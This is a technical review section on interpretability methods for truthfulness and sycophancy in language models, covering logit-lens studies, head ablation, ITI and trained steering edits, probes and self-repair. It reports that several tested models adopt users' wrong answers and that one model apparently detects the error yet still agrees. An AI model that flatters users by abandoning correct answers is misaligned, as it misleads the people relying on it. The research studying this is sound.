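Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, tested seven models on MMLU and found that the models chose the user's wrong answer 63.7% of the time on average. Users' claims of expertise made little difference. The researchers tracked the answer across layers with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the residual stream at an earlier layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, predictions for prompts with and without the user's opinion diverged at around layers 16 to 19. When the user had stated an opinion, the model never developed a strong preference for the correct answer, despite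 the paper's title. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that this is because the opinion is already present when retrieval begins, so the model retrieves the user's answer from the start instead of retrieving a correct answer and then replacing it.

Wang and colleagues also patched an entire layer and could induce or reduce sycophancy. In Llama-3.1-8B they patched the last of 32 layers, where the residual stream already contains nearly everything that determines the output. The result confirms that the late state affects sycophancy but doesn't show where the change begins.

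Pandey's logit-lens results vary by model. The difference between trials where the model resisted and trials where it agreed peaked before the final layer in Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, but grew until the final layer in Llama-3.1-70B. Even an early peak shows only that the two kinds of trial differ most at that layer. It doesn't establish that the model preferred the correct answer in the trials where it agreed.

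Qwen3-8B may be the best evidence that a model can register an error and still agree with the user. It agreed with every mistaken user in Pandey's test, yet a probe trained on its activations for right and wrong user claims separated true from false statements with a score of 0.85. The logit lens could miss such a signal because it only detects information in a form that the output step can use.

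### Do these heads drive truthful answers?

If a head drives truthful answers in general, removing it should make the model less accurate on ordinary questions. By that standard, none of the heads in the table qualifies:

| Heads set to zero | When the user is wrong | Without a user's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| 13 shared heads, Gemma-2-2B | Agreement rises from 28% to 81% | Accuracy goes from 69% to 70% |
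| 25 shared heads, Qwen3-8B | Agreement falls by 61 points | Accuracy stays at 50% |
| Single opinion heads, Llama-3.1-8B | Accuracy rises by up to 44 points | Accuracy falls by at most 6 points |

But the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B clearly matter for truthful answers when the user is mistaken. Whether that supports the claim depends on $\mathcal{D}$, the distribution of prompts the claim covers. Suppose each extra agreement replaces a truthful answer, so that zeroing the heads lowers the rate of truthful answers by 53 points when the user is wrong and raises it by 1 point otherwise. If half the prompts contain a false claim by the user, the average loss is $0.5 \times 53 - 0.5 \times 1 = 26$ points. If only 5% do, it is $0.05 \times 53 - 0.95 \times 1 = 1.7$ points. A researcher who tested only plain questions would conclude that the heads were irrelevant to truthfulness.

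Ablating the opinion heads makes the model more accurate when the user is wrong, but when the user is right, the same heads presumably help it answer correctly. Chen and colleagues excluded such cases by keeping only questions the model could already answer and pairing them with wrong opinions. On harder questions with well-informed users, ablating these heads could make the model less accurate.

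Which heads matter also depends on how the user applies pressure. In Llama-3.1-8B, eight of the top ten opinion heads for the original prompts were also in the top ten for a second-round challenge that proposed a specific wrong answer. When the user only asked "Are you sure?", four of the top ten heads matched those for the specific challenge, and the correlation between the effects of early heads was 0.27. Several of the heads that mattered only for this vaguer challenge carried the model's original correct answer, which they apparently helped to suppress. Ablating the heads that respond to "I believe the answer is Sydney" may therefore do little to stop a model from abandoning the correct answer, Canberra, when the user only expresses doubt.

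## The case that no location is special

The third view is that truthful answers don't depend on any particular attention heads or neurons. The main evidence for it comes from a re-examination of a well-known steering method that adds vectors to the outputs of a few selected heads. Those heads no longer looked special once the researchers also searched for the best possible edit at random heads.

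### Steering the heads with the best probes

*Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) introduced ITI, a method that makes a model's answers more truthful without retraining it. The researcher runs the model on TruthfulQA questions, each followed by a true or false answer, and records the output of every attention head at the last token. The researcher then trains a logistic regression probe on each head's output to distinguish true answers from false ones, and selects the few heads whose probes are most accurate on held-out examples.

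Each of these heads gets its own steering direction. Let $\mu_m^+$ be the average output of head $m$ over true answers and $\mu_m^-$ its average over false ones. The direction is the difference between them, scaled to length 1:

$$\theta_m = \frac{\mu_m^+ - \mu_m^-}{\|\mu_m^+ - \mu_m^-\|}$$

While the model writes its answer, the researcher changes the head's output $o_m$ at every new token:

$$o_m \leftarrow o_m + \alpha\,\sigma_m\,\theta_m$$

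Here $\sigma_m$ is the standard deviation of the head's outputs along $\theta_m$, and $\alpha$ is a strength that all the selected heads share. Multiplying by $\sigma_m$ shifts each head's output in proportion to how much it normally varies along that direction. If $\sigma_m = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 15$, the output moves 3 units along $\theta_m$, whatever the question.

ITI makes answers more truthful but also less informative. *LoFiT* (Yin, Ye and Durrett, 2024) applied it to Llama 2-7B. The share of free-text answers that GPT-4 judged truthful rose from 35.7% to 52.3%, while the share it judged informative fell from about 93% to 81%.

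### Selected heads against random heads

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) asked how much the success of such an edit reveals about where a model encodes truthfulness. They used Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, and selected the 16 with the most accurate probes. Two trained judge models scored the free-text answers for truthfulness and informativeness, and the main measure was the product of the two average scores. A model that always replied "No comment" would score zero on this measure because its answers would be perfectly truthful but uninformative.

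For comparison, Wang and Veitch drew 16 heads at random, calculated ITI vectors for them in the same way and tried a range of strengths. They repeated this with 16 random draws. The selected heads scored significantly higher ($p = 1.6 \times 10^{-8}$), and steering random heads often had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. They report that the original ITI experiments also found steering every head no better than steering the selected ones. These results seem to show that the selected heads are specially connected to truthfulness.

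However, the probes and the steering vectors come from the same activations. If a head's outputs barely differ between true and false answers, its probe will be inaccurate, and the difference between its average outputs for the two will be mostly noise. A random head is therefore likely to get a poor steering vector, and steering it might fail for that reason even if a better vector would have worked.

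### Searching for the best edit

To remove this disadvantage, Wang and Veitch trained the edit directly. They paired the true and false reference answers to each question and used a preference objective called IPO, which developers normally use to train whole models on pairs of better and worse replies. Let $\pi_0$ be the original model, $\pi_\phi$ the edited one, and $y_i^+$ and $y_i^-$ the true and false answers to question $x_i$. The edit changes the log-odds of the true answer over the false one by

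$$\rho_i = \log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_i^+ \mid x_i)}{\pi_\phi(y_i^- \mid x_i)} - \log\frac{\pi_0(y_i^+ \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(y_i^- \mid x_i)}$$

and training minimises

$$\sum_i \left(\rho_i - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

The constant $\tau$ sets a target for the change. Wang and Veitch tried values from 0.1 to 0.5. At $\tau = 0.5$ the target is 1, so the edit should multiply the odds of the true answer over the false one by about 2.7. The objective penalizes overshooting the target as much as falling short by the same amount, which discourages edits that distort the rest of the model's output.

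The edit also has to stay within the chosen heads. Let $o_\ell$ be the outputs of all the heads in layer $\ell$, joined into one long vector, and let $S_\ell$ be the chosen heads in that layer. The edit adds

$$(c_\ell \cdot o_\ell)\sum_{m \in S_\ell} W_O^m\, b_m$$

to the residual stream, where $W_O^m$ is head $m$'s output matrix, as before. Training finds both the push $b_m$ for each chosen head and the vector $c_\ell$, which makes the strength of the push depend on the current activations. If the strength were a constant $\alpha$ and $b_m$ were $\sigma_m\theta_m$, this would be ITI. The trained edit therefore includes ITI's options and many others.

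### Random heads catch up

Wang and Veitch first trained the edit on all heads to estimate the best result that tuning the whole model could achieve, although the edit changes only the attention blocks' output matrices. This gave a nearly perfect balance of truthfulness and informativeness, far better than ITI. Restricting the edit to the 16 selected heads worked about as well, which on its own would look like strong evidence that truthfulness is located in those heads.

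Wang and Veitch trained edits at the same random sets of heads that had performed poorly with ITI vectors, and these edits were often just as effective as those at the selected heads. The selected heads' earlier advantage had therefore come largely from their better steering vectors.

An optimiser that can edit 16 heads may have enough freedom to produce almost any behaviour. To check this, Wang and Veitch drew 24 single heads at random and trained an edit at each one. At five of these heads, the edit worked as well as editing the whole model, and none of the five had high probe accuracy. If they had tested only one of the five, they could have reported that a single head controls truthfulness. Because several heads worked, none of them can be the unique location.

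Five of the 24 heads matched the full edit, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 7% to 42% for the share of such heads, or roughly 70 to 430 of the model's 1,024. But the other 19 did not match it, so heads do seem to differ in how well they can control the output. Probe accuracy, however, is a poor guide to which ones work best.

The single-head edits may also depend on more than one head. Wang and Veitch apply each edit at a single head, but the vector $c_\ell$, which sets the edit's strength, can use the outputs of every head in the layer. An edit at a random head could therefore depend on information about truth from the other 31 heads, so the five heads may not carry any such information themselves. The results still count against the claim that the selected heads are the only place from which one can control truthfulness.

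### Trained edits in three other models

Yin and colleagues' method, LoFiT, avoids this problem because it adds a fixed vector to each chosen head. It first learns scaling factors for the outputs of all heads and selects the heads with the largest factors. It then discards these factors and trains the vectors. Yin and colleagues also trained vectors at random heads and at the heads that ITI would select, using about 3% of each model's heads in every case. The table shows the percentage of TruthfulQA questions on which the model gave the true answer a higher probability than any false one.

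| Model | No edit | Random heads | Heads with the best probes | Heads selected by LoFiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 31.5 | 55.2 | 56.7 | 60.5 |
| Llama 2-7B | 28.4 | 46.6 | 57.1 | 58.1 |
| Llama 2-13B | 29.1 | 54.3 | 56.5 | 56.7 |

Random heads achieved 61% to 91% of the gain from LoFiT's own selection. Most of the improvement therefore came from training the vectors, as Wang and Veitch's results would suggest. But random heads scored lowest of the three selections in every model, and in Llama 2-7B they were more than 10 points behind the heads with the best probes, a gap too large to treat as noise.

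Two other comparisons suggest that location matters to some extent. When Yin and colleagues concentrated the edits in the layers with the most accurate probes, instead of choosing individual heads, Llama 2-13B scored only 31.5%, barely better than with no edit. Using heads that LoFiT had selected for a different task gave TruthfulQA scores up to 10 points lower than using those it had selected for TruthfulQA, and in Llama 2-13B it could be worse than using random heads. If every set of heads worked equally well, neither choice should have done so much worse than a random one.

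### Controlling an answer and relying on a component

The strongest reply to Wang and Veitch is that editing and ablation answer different questions. A successful edit shows that changing a component can control the output. Ablation tests whether the unmodified model relies on what the component normally does. For a component $M$ with ablated value $m_0$, and a set $G$ of edits that the researcher allows, the two quantities are

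$$\text{reliance} = \mathbb{E}\left[Y(x, M(x)) - Y(x, m_0)\right]$$

$$\text{control} = \max_{g \in G}\, \mathbb{E}\left[Y(x, g(x)) - Y(x, M(x))\right]$$

where $Y$ is truthful-answer probability, as before. Suppose a model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.60. One head passes on the name of the country, and ablating it lowers the probability to 0.25. Another head only responds to punctuation, and ablating it changes nothing. A trained edit might raise the probability to 0.95 at either head, because both can add a vector to the residual stream that later layers convert into the right answer. The two heads are equal in control, but the model relies on only one of them.

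Whether a head can control truthfulness also depends on which edits $G$ contains. Few heads can if $G$ contains only ITI vectors, but many can if it contains every edit that Wang and Veitch's optimiser can find. Neither result shows how much the answer would change if the head's normal output were missing.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, drew a similar distinction for individual facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completed correctly. For each one, they used causal tracing to measure how much of the correct answer's probability they could restore at each layer. They then used editing methods, mainly ROME from Meng and colleagues' paper, to change the feed-forward weights at various layers so that the model would output a false answer instead.

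Edits generally did not work better where tracing effects were larger, though they should have if the best place to edit a fact is where tracing locates it. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the default for ROME, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%. ROME succeeded so often at nearly every layer that there was little variation to explain, but the results were similar with three other editing methods and with other goals, such as erasing a fact. Across all of these, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation.

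Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that the model builds up in others: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They conclude that causal tracing answers a different question from editing, not that it is wrong. In *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) likewise dispute the assumption that the location of parameters indicates how effectively changing them removes knowledge.

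Wang and Veitch's experiments measure whether intervening at a location can control truthfulness, not whether the model relies on that location to answer truthfully. Their result undermines the inference that a location is special because steering there works, including the inference that ITI seemed to support. It doesn't undermine Li and colleagues' evidence for truth neurons, which comes from ablation and has different weaknesses. Wang and Veitch's claim that truthfulness "does not appear to be localizable" therefore goes further than their experiments support.

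Wang and Veitch also consider other meanings of localization. In the weakest sense, it means only that an edit at a location can change the behaviour, which is true of many locations. In the strongest sense, the location is unique or at least necessary, which would have to be true for someone to monitor a model's truthfulness by watching a few heads. Wang and Veitch accept that there may be useful meanings in between, but they see none that a location could meet if editing it worked no better than editing a random one. This argument is convincing if the goal is to control the model, but a head could be no better to edit than a random one and still be necessary for the model's normal answers.

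After the trained edits, the heads with the best probes still scored slightly higher than random heads on one measure, multiple-choice questions, where the score depends on the probabilities of fixed answers. Their advantage had been larger with ITI vectors. Wang and Veitch suggest that these heads might affect what the model "knows" more than what it writes, though they caution that this isn't rigorous evidence of localization. Most experiments on components also measure the probabilities of given answers, so random and selected heads may be less interchangeable in those experiments than the free-text results imply.

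### What a probe detects and what changes the answer

Selecting heads by probe accuracy assumes that a component matters more if its activations reveal more about the truth. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested a similar assumption inside a single truth probe. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer incorrectly when asked whether factual statements were true. They used a probe from Bürger and colleagues (2024), which is a direction in the residual stream. At layer 20 it separated true from false statements with a score of 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing.

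Tiwari and colleagues divided the residual stream into smaller parts with a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to approximate each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large collection. Each direction is called a feature. Their autoencoder had 16,384 features, most of which are inactive on any given prompt. If feature $i$ has direction $d_i$ and activation $f_i$, and the probe's direction is $w$, the probe's score is approximately

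$$w \cdot h \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w \cdot d_i)$$

They ranked the features once by $|w \cdot d_i|$, which measures how closely a feature aligns with the probe, and once by the gradient of the difference between the "True" and "False" logits, which measures how sensitive the answer is to a small change in the feature. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings. Chance would predict fewer than one, so the rankings are related, but most features that align closely with the probe are not among those the answer is most sensitive to.

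Tiwari and colleagues then removed sets of 16 features by subtracting $f_i d_i$ for each one, and measured how often the answer changed. "Shared features" in the table rank near the top of both rankings. The features in the first row come from a separate optimisation that used both how strongly each feature was active and its alignment with the probe.

| What they removed | Answers that changed | Change in the probe's score |
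|---|---|---|
| Features that contribute most to the probe's score | 17.6% | 39.9% |
| Shared features | 12.1% | 4.9% |
| Features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 16.4% |
| Features with the largest gradients | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| Random features | 0.8% | 0.2% |

Removing the shared features changed twice as many answers as removing the aligned ones, although it moved the probe's score much less. The size of the intervention doesn't explain the difference in answers, because the aligned features made up 13.9% of the length of the residual stream vector and the shared ones only 5.7%. A feature can therefore strongly affect a probe's score while having little effect on the model's answers.

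But the paper's title overstates its results. Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1% of answers, so the direction affects behaviour. The features that contributed most to the probe's score also changed more answers than any other set. Tiwari and colleagues therefore conclude that the failure is specific to rankings that ignore how active a feature is.

The features may also have more to do with answering "True" than with truth. In one test, Gemma answered "True" to 710 of 800 statements before the intervention. Removing the shared features switched 86 of these answers to "False" and only 4 of the other 90 to "True". Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so the intervention did not make the model more honest. The experiment gives the third view only partial support. It shows that a probe can point to the wrong features, but it also shows that some features matter far more than others,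 since 16 of them produced two-thirds of the whole direction's effect.

Several other studies found a gap between detecting a property and controlling it:

- In Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026), in *COMPASS*, steering the heads that best revealed whether Llama-3.1-8B would solve a mathematics problem cut its accuracy from 40.8% to 23.6%. Steering eight heads chosen for their estimated effect on the output raised it to 45.0%, and eight random heads left it at 41.1%, but all of these edits used fixed vectors, not trained ones.
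- *LocUS* (2026) reports that probes could detect a property in many heads, while only a few heads contributed strongly to it.
- *ChainSearch* (2026) found no consistent benefit from steering towards correct reasoning, at either selected or random heads.
- Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, found that the direction that better revealed the truth at one layer of Gemma-2-9B had less influence on the model's answers.
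- *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) reports that directions from which one can detect empathy gave at most partial control over it.
- In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), correcting an error in earlier reasoning made a probe for such errors respond far less often, without a proportional gain in accuracy.

*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) suggests that the gap may depend on the quality of the probe. Removing directions with probe scores of 0.632 and 0.710 had no effect on behaviour, even though the 0.632 score was statistically significant. Removing one that scored 0.778 reduced the rate of answer changes by 4.8 percentage points. These results come from three models, which are too few to establish a threshold.

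### What would count against this view

The most direct test would use ablation. A researcher would use some questions to select a set of components, ablate the set on new questions, and compare the loss of truthfulness with the losses from ablating many random sets with the same number of components in each layer. If no location is special, the loss from the selected set should fall within the range of losses from the random sets.

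*State Transfer Reveals Reuse in Controlled Routing* (2026) reports the kind of result that would contradict the claim that no location is special, but on a task unrelated to truthfulness. Ablating 12 selected heads lowered accuracy by 4.0 percentage points. Ablating 60 random sets with the same distribution over layers lowered it by 0.4 points on average and 1.5 at most. If the selected set were no different from the random ones, it would have a 1 in 61 chance of causing the largest drop.

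Pandey's ablations in Gemma-2-2B come closest to such a result for truthful answers. Ablating the 13 shared heads had over six times the effect of ablating random heads with output matrices of the same size. That is already hard to reconcile with a strict version of the third view, at least when the user is mistaken. The much smaller difference in Mistral-7B fits that view better.

Trained edits could also provide evidence against the view if researchers limited the size of the edits, because many heads can control the output when the edit is large enough. If editing selected heads under a tight limit made free-text answers more truthful, and editing random heads did not, the selected heads would be better places to intervene.

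Even a set of components that clearly beats random sets might have equally good alternatives, as the changing roles of heads in Nam and colleagues' experiments suggest. To check, a researcher could exclude the first set and search again. If no other set of similar size caused a comparable loss of truthfulness, the model would depend on the first set, and the third view would be wrong about that model and those prompts.

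## What a drop after ablation does and does not show

If a model gives fewer truthful answers after a researcher ablates a head, the head may have carried information that separates true answers from false ones. But the model may instead have lost an ability that every question requires, such as replying with a letter, or the replacement activation may have disrupted the computation in later layers.

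Ablation can easily cause general damage. In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026), zeroing a small set of "keystone" neurons made a language model collapse, while zeroing random neurons from the same kinds of module did limited harm. Zeroing the keystone neurons would presumably also lower TruthfulQA scores more than zeroing random ones, even if they had no special connection to truth. Smaller failures are harder to spot. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) examines individual wrong answers to mathematics problems after zero ablation of selected heads. Sometimes the model kept reasoning but never reached the phrase "The answer is". Sometimes it copied the answer to a worked example in the prompt, or repeated the same operation. Accuracy scores don't distinguish these failures from ordinary arithmetic mistakes.

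### Four replacement values

Every ablation replaces the component's activation with something else, and the choice of replacement affects what a drop means. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish two ways a replacement can do harm, deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information about the prompt that the model would have used, and it is the only one of the two that reflects what the component contributed. Spoofing inserts misleading information, so that later layers treat the prompt as a different one or receive a mixture of signals that never occurred in training.

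| Replacement | What it keeps | Question it answers | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Nothing | What happens if the component writes nothing? | Zero may be far from any normal output, and later layers may read it as a signal |
| Mean over a dataset | Whatever the component writes on every prompt | How much does the prompt-specific part matter? | The average may be a value that no prompt produces |
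| Resampled from another prompt | A realistic output | What happens if the component responds to an unrelated prompt? | It brings in information about the wrong question |
| Optimal constant | Whatever fixed output does the least harm | How well can the model do without prompt-specific information from this component? | The constant may be unnatural, or may push towards a good guess |

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put these replacements on a common scale for neurons that respond differently to true and false statements. Take a statement $x$ and a partner $x'$ that differs only in being false where $x$ is true, or the reverse. If the neuron's activations on the two are $a(x)$ and $a(x')$, with midpoint $m$, then setting the neuron to the value $v$ gives a dose of

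$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{a(x') - a(x)}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes its information about truth, and −1 gives it the partner's activation. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Setting it to the average, 2, gives a dose of 0 on both. Resampling gives a dose of 1 or −1 if the donor is one of these two prompts. Zeroing gives a dose of −2 on the true statement, so the neuron signals "false" more strongly than it does on a real falsehood. On the false statement, zeroing gives a dose of +2, which strengthens the correct signal. Zeroing this neuron would therefore make the model worse on true statements and perhaps better on false ones, although the researcher meant only to remove information.

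Ahmad and colleagues found that, in real models, the dose from zero or mean ablation varies between pairs of statements. It can become very large when the neuron's two activations barely differ, because the formula divides by that difference.

Li and Janson propose using the constant that disturbs the model's predictions least:

$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathcal{L}\big(f(x; a),\, f(x)\big)\big]$$

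Here $f(x)$ is the model's normal prediction, $f(x;a)$ is its prediction with the component fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart the two predictions are. No replacement that ignores the prompt can have a lower average loss than the best constant. Resampling, for instance, tries many constants at random, and their average loss can't be lower than the loss for the best one.

For the median component on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the loss under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss under zero ablation, 17.7% of the loss under resampling and 33.0% of the loss under mean ablation. By Li and Janson's definitions, spoofing therefore caused most of the loss under the three older methods. The choice of method also changed which components looked important. Li and Janson compared each method's ranking of components with the ranking from patching in activations from a carefully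 matched prompt. The rank correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, about 0.83 for mean ablation and resampling, and 0.590 for zero ablation.

Optimal ablation may understate a head's effect in experiments on truthfulness. True answers in TruthfulQA open with a negation more often than false ones do, so the best constant might push the model towards negated answers and replace part of what the head contributed. Researchers also have to fit the constant on different questions from those they test. It is probably best to treat the result as a cautious estimate and report it beside a simpler one.

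An ablation result is more convincing when different replacements have similar effects. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), zeroing five heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered performance on grade-school mathematics problems by 40.6%, and replacing them with their averages lowered it by 36.3%. General performance fell by about 1% either way. But Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, found less agreement when they ablated everything outside the IOI circuit and measured how much of the behaviour survived. Resampling gave systematically lower scores than mean ablation, and averaging over more prompts raised the scores. They warn that the people who found the circuit might have found a different one with another method.

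### Activations the model never normally produces

Resampling can produce an unnatural combination of activations even though each inserted value comes from a real prompt. Suppose two neurons' joint activations always lie within a circle of radius 1 centred on the origin. If one prompt gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1), copying the first neuron's value from the first prompt into the second gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the circle. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove that this eventually happens for almost any shape except a box aligned with the neurons. They also measure such departures in real models for three common intervention methods.

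An activation can leave its normal range without changing the output if the direction in which it moved doesn't affect later layers. It is more worrying when an intervention activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after the intervention. Grant and colleagues built a tiny network that assigns a positive score to inputs of class A and zero to those of class B. When they added the average difference between the classes to one of the B inputs, its score rose to 0.5, so the network classified it as A. But the whole score came from a unit that was inactive on every natural input, so the intervention changed the decision without using the network's normal way of recognising class A.

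Many truthfulness experiments steer a model with the same kind of difference between averages, and ablation carries a similar risk. Replacing a head's output could activate a pathway that lowers the probability of "Canberra" even if the head had no part in producing the answer. Grant and colleagues also show that an intervention can appear harmless in one context and change the answer in another. They recommend reporting how far activations depart from their normal range and testing interventions in several contexts.

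### An audit of head ablation in GPT-2

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, checked a head-ablation experiment on GPT-2 small from the code to the final interpretation. In the copying task, the model read four common words, then the first three again, and had to supply the fourth.

The code turned out to be ablating the wrong thing. Researchers usually ablate a head with a hook, a piece of code that changes activations while the model runs. An attention block joins the outputs of its heads, $o_1, \dots, o_n$, and multiplies them by an output matrix, which gives

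$$\mathrm{Attn} = \sum_{h=1}^{n} W_O^h\, o_h$$

To remove head 2, the hook has to set $o_2$ to zero before this multiplication. The original code instead zeroed a slice of the finished sum. GPT-2 small has 12 heads per layer and 768 numbers in each residual-stream vector, so this removes 64 numbers, and every head contributes to each of those 64.

When Huang compared a misplaced ablation hook with a correct one, the effects they measured for the 144 heads had a correlation of only 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. The problem is easy to miss because both versions run without errors and produce a plausible ranking. Huang's code now checks that the hook zeroes exactly the intended head and that removing the hook restores the original output.

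Testing an ablation with a predictable result also helps. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) does this on 116 prompts for which Minerva-7B states the truth. Removing the direction for the true answer's token from the activations made the answer disappear on 99 prompts, while removing a random direction of equal length did so on 3. The paper presents this only as a check on the method, since removing a word's direction should remove the word.

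Some of the effects in Huang's experiment did not show up in accuracy. GPT-2 small was right on 99.5% of the copying prompts. The average log-probability of the correct word was −0.83 nats (natural-log units), or a typical probability of about 0.44. That was usually enough to make it the most likely word, but the probability could fall considerably without changing the answer. On a second task, simple addition, accuracy was already 0%, so it couldn't fall. Huang therefore ranked the heads by log-probability.

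Huang selected the five heads with the largest effects on half of the copying prompts and measured their effects on the other half. Ablating one of them lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.412 nats on average, enough to reduce a probability of 0.44 to 0.29. The average drop was 0.029 nats for random heads and 0.051 nats for random heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random draws of either kind matched the selected heads' average. The effect therefore holds on new prompts of the same kind. However, Huang ablated the heads one at a time, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when all five are missing.

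The evidence that the heads were specific to copying was much weaker. Ablating them also lowered the log-probability of correct sums by about 0.27 nats, two-thirds of the effect on copying and only 0.139 nats less. Random sets of heads showed a difference at least this large with a probability of 0.078. In a single larger run that Huang had committed to in advance, with 500 examples per task, the difference shrank to 0.056 nats and the probability rose to 0.274, although the selected heads still had a clearly larger effect on copying than the controls. A smaller model, DistilGPT2, did show specificity ($p = 0.001$).

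Addition was an awkward choice for this comparison because GPT-2 small can't add. Its average log-probability for the correct sum was −7.44 nats, a probability of about 0.0006. Changes in such a small probability may have little to do with arithmetic. A better comparison would use a task that the model does well but not perfectly.

Copying has nothing to do with truth, and the prompt contains the answer, so the findings about these heads and the sizes of their effects don't apply to truthful answers. But the same mistakes can occur in studies of truthful answers. OLMo-2-7B in the truth neuron experiments and Qwen3-8B in Pandey's were already at or near chance before any ablation, so log-probability differences might have shown effects that accuracy missed.

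### Fair controls and unrelated tasks

Huang's controls match the selected heads by number and layer but not by how much they write to the residual stream. Ablating a head with a large output may do more damage than ablating its neighbours, whatever information the head carries. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) reports that ablating one head in Gemma 4 31B did 2.8 times as much harm as ablating heads with similar activation sizes, but only 1.2 times as much as ablating heads with output matrices of similar size. In *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), a small model seemed to regulate one unusually large activation in a special way, but this no longer looked special when the researchers compared it with other large activations.

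An ablation effect can remain after features are matched by activation size. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compared features that respond to a single token with other features of similar activation size in Gemma-2-2B. Ablating the single-token features did more damage, even among the quarter with the smallest activations.

For attention heads, the relevant size is how far the ablation moves the residual stream. If $S_\ell$ is the selected heads in layer $\ell$ and $v_h$ is the replacement for head $h$'s output, this is

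$$c_\ell(S) = \mathbb{E}_x \left\| \sum_{h \in S_\ell} W_O^h\,\big(o_h(x) - v_h\big) \right\|$$

A fair control set has the same number of heads in each layer and a similar $c_\ell$. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) uses a related method for sparse autoencoder features, adding random features until their combined contribution has the required length. Patching experiments also need a control for the source of the new activation. *The Point of No Return* (2026) patches activations from honest text into heads linked to deception, then repeats the experiment with activations from unrelated deceptive text. If both patches reduced deception equally, the effect would come from replacing the heads' normal output rather than from the honesty of the source text.

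Even a selected set that clearly beats random ones may not be specific to its task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this with six tasks in five models, including arithmetic, IOI and two sets of science questions. For each task they found the attention heads and feed-forward blocks that mattered most on at least half of the examples. Zeroing these components usually did more harm than zeroing a random set with the same number of each type. They then measured the specificity gap:

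$$\mathrm{gap}_A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B$$

where $\Delta_A^B$ is the loss of accuracy on task $A$ after zeroing the components for task $B$. With their main selection method, the average gap was only 0.7 percentage points, so the components for another task were almost as important as the task's own. A second method gave 5.4 points. The conclusions held when they replaced activations with averages. For individual neurons, the gaps were much larger, at 29.4 and 26.8 points.

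Much of the overlap came from whole feed-forward blocks, which probably do work that every task needs, so a study of heads alone might find more specificity. The design still has an advantage over Huang's because it compares different ablations on one task, so researchers don't have to decide whether a loss on copying is equivalent to the same loss on addition. In an experiment on truthfulness, a researcher could ablate the heads selected for an unrelated task and check whether truthfulness drops just as much.

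### When other components make up for the loss

A small drop can mislead as well. Sometimes later components change their outputs after an ablation in a way that offsets the loss, which researchers call self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect, meaning what its own output adds to that logit. If a head directly adds 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

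They resampled single heads in several families of models on ordinary text and found self-repair for many heads in later layers. It was usually incomplete, and it varied greatly from token to token. For some tokens the model did better without the head. Part of the effect came from normalisation, the step that rescales the residual stream. If $S$ and $S'$ are the scaling factors before and after the ablation, then for a head whose output no other component reads,

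$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Removing a head often reduces the norm of the residual stream, so normalisation divides by a smaller number and scales up the remaining contributions to the logit. If the original logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5 and the ratio of the old divisor to the new one is 1.02, the logit changes by $0.2 - 0.51 = -0.31$ instead of −0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation can offset around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they consider this figure rough. Zero ablation can change the divisor especially strongly, so they suggest avoiding it or holding the divisor fixed.

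Another part came from neurons that normally cancel some of what the head writes. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3 even though no other component has taken over the head's function.

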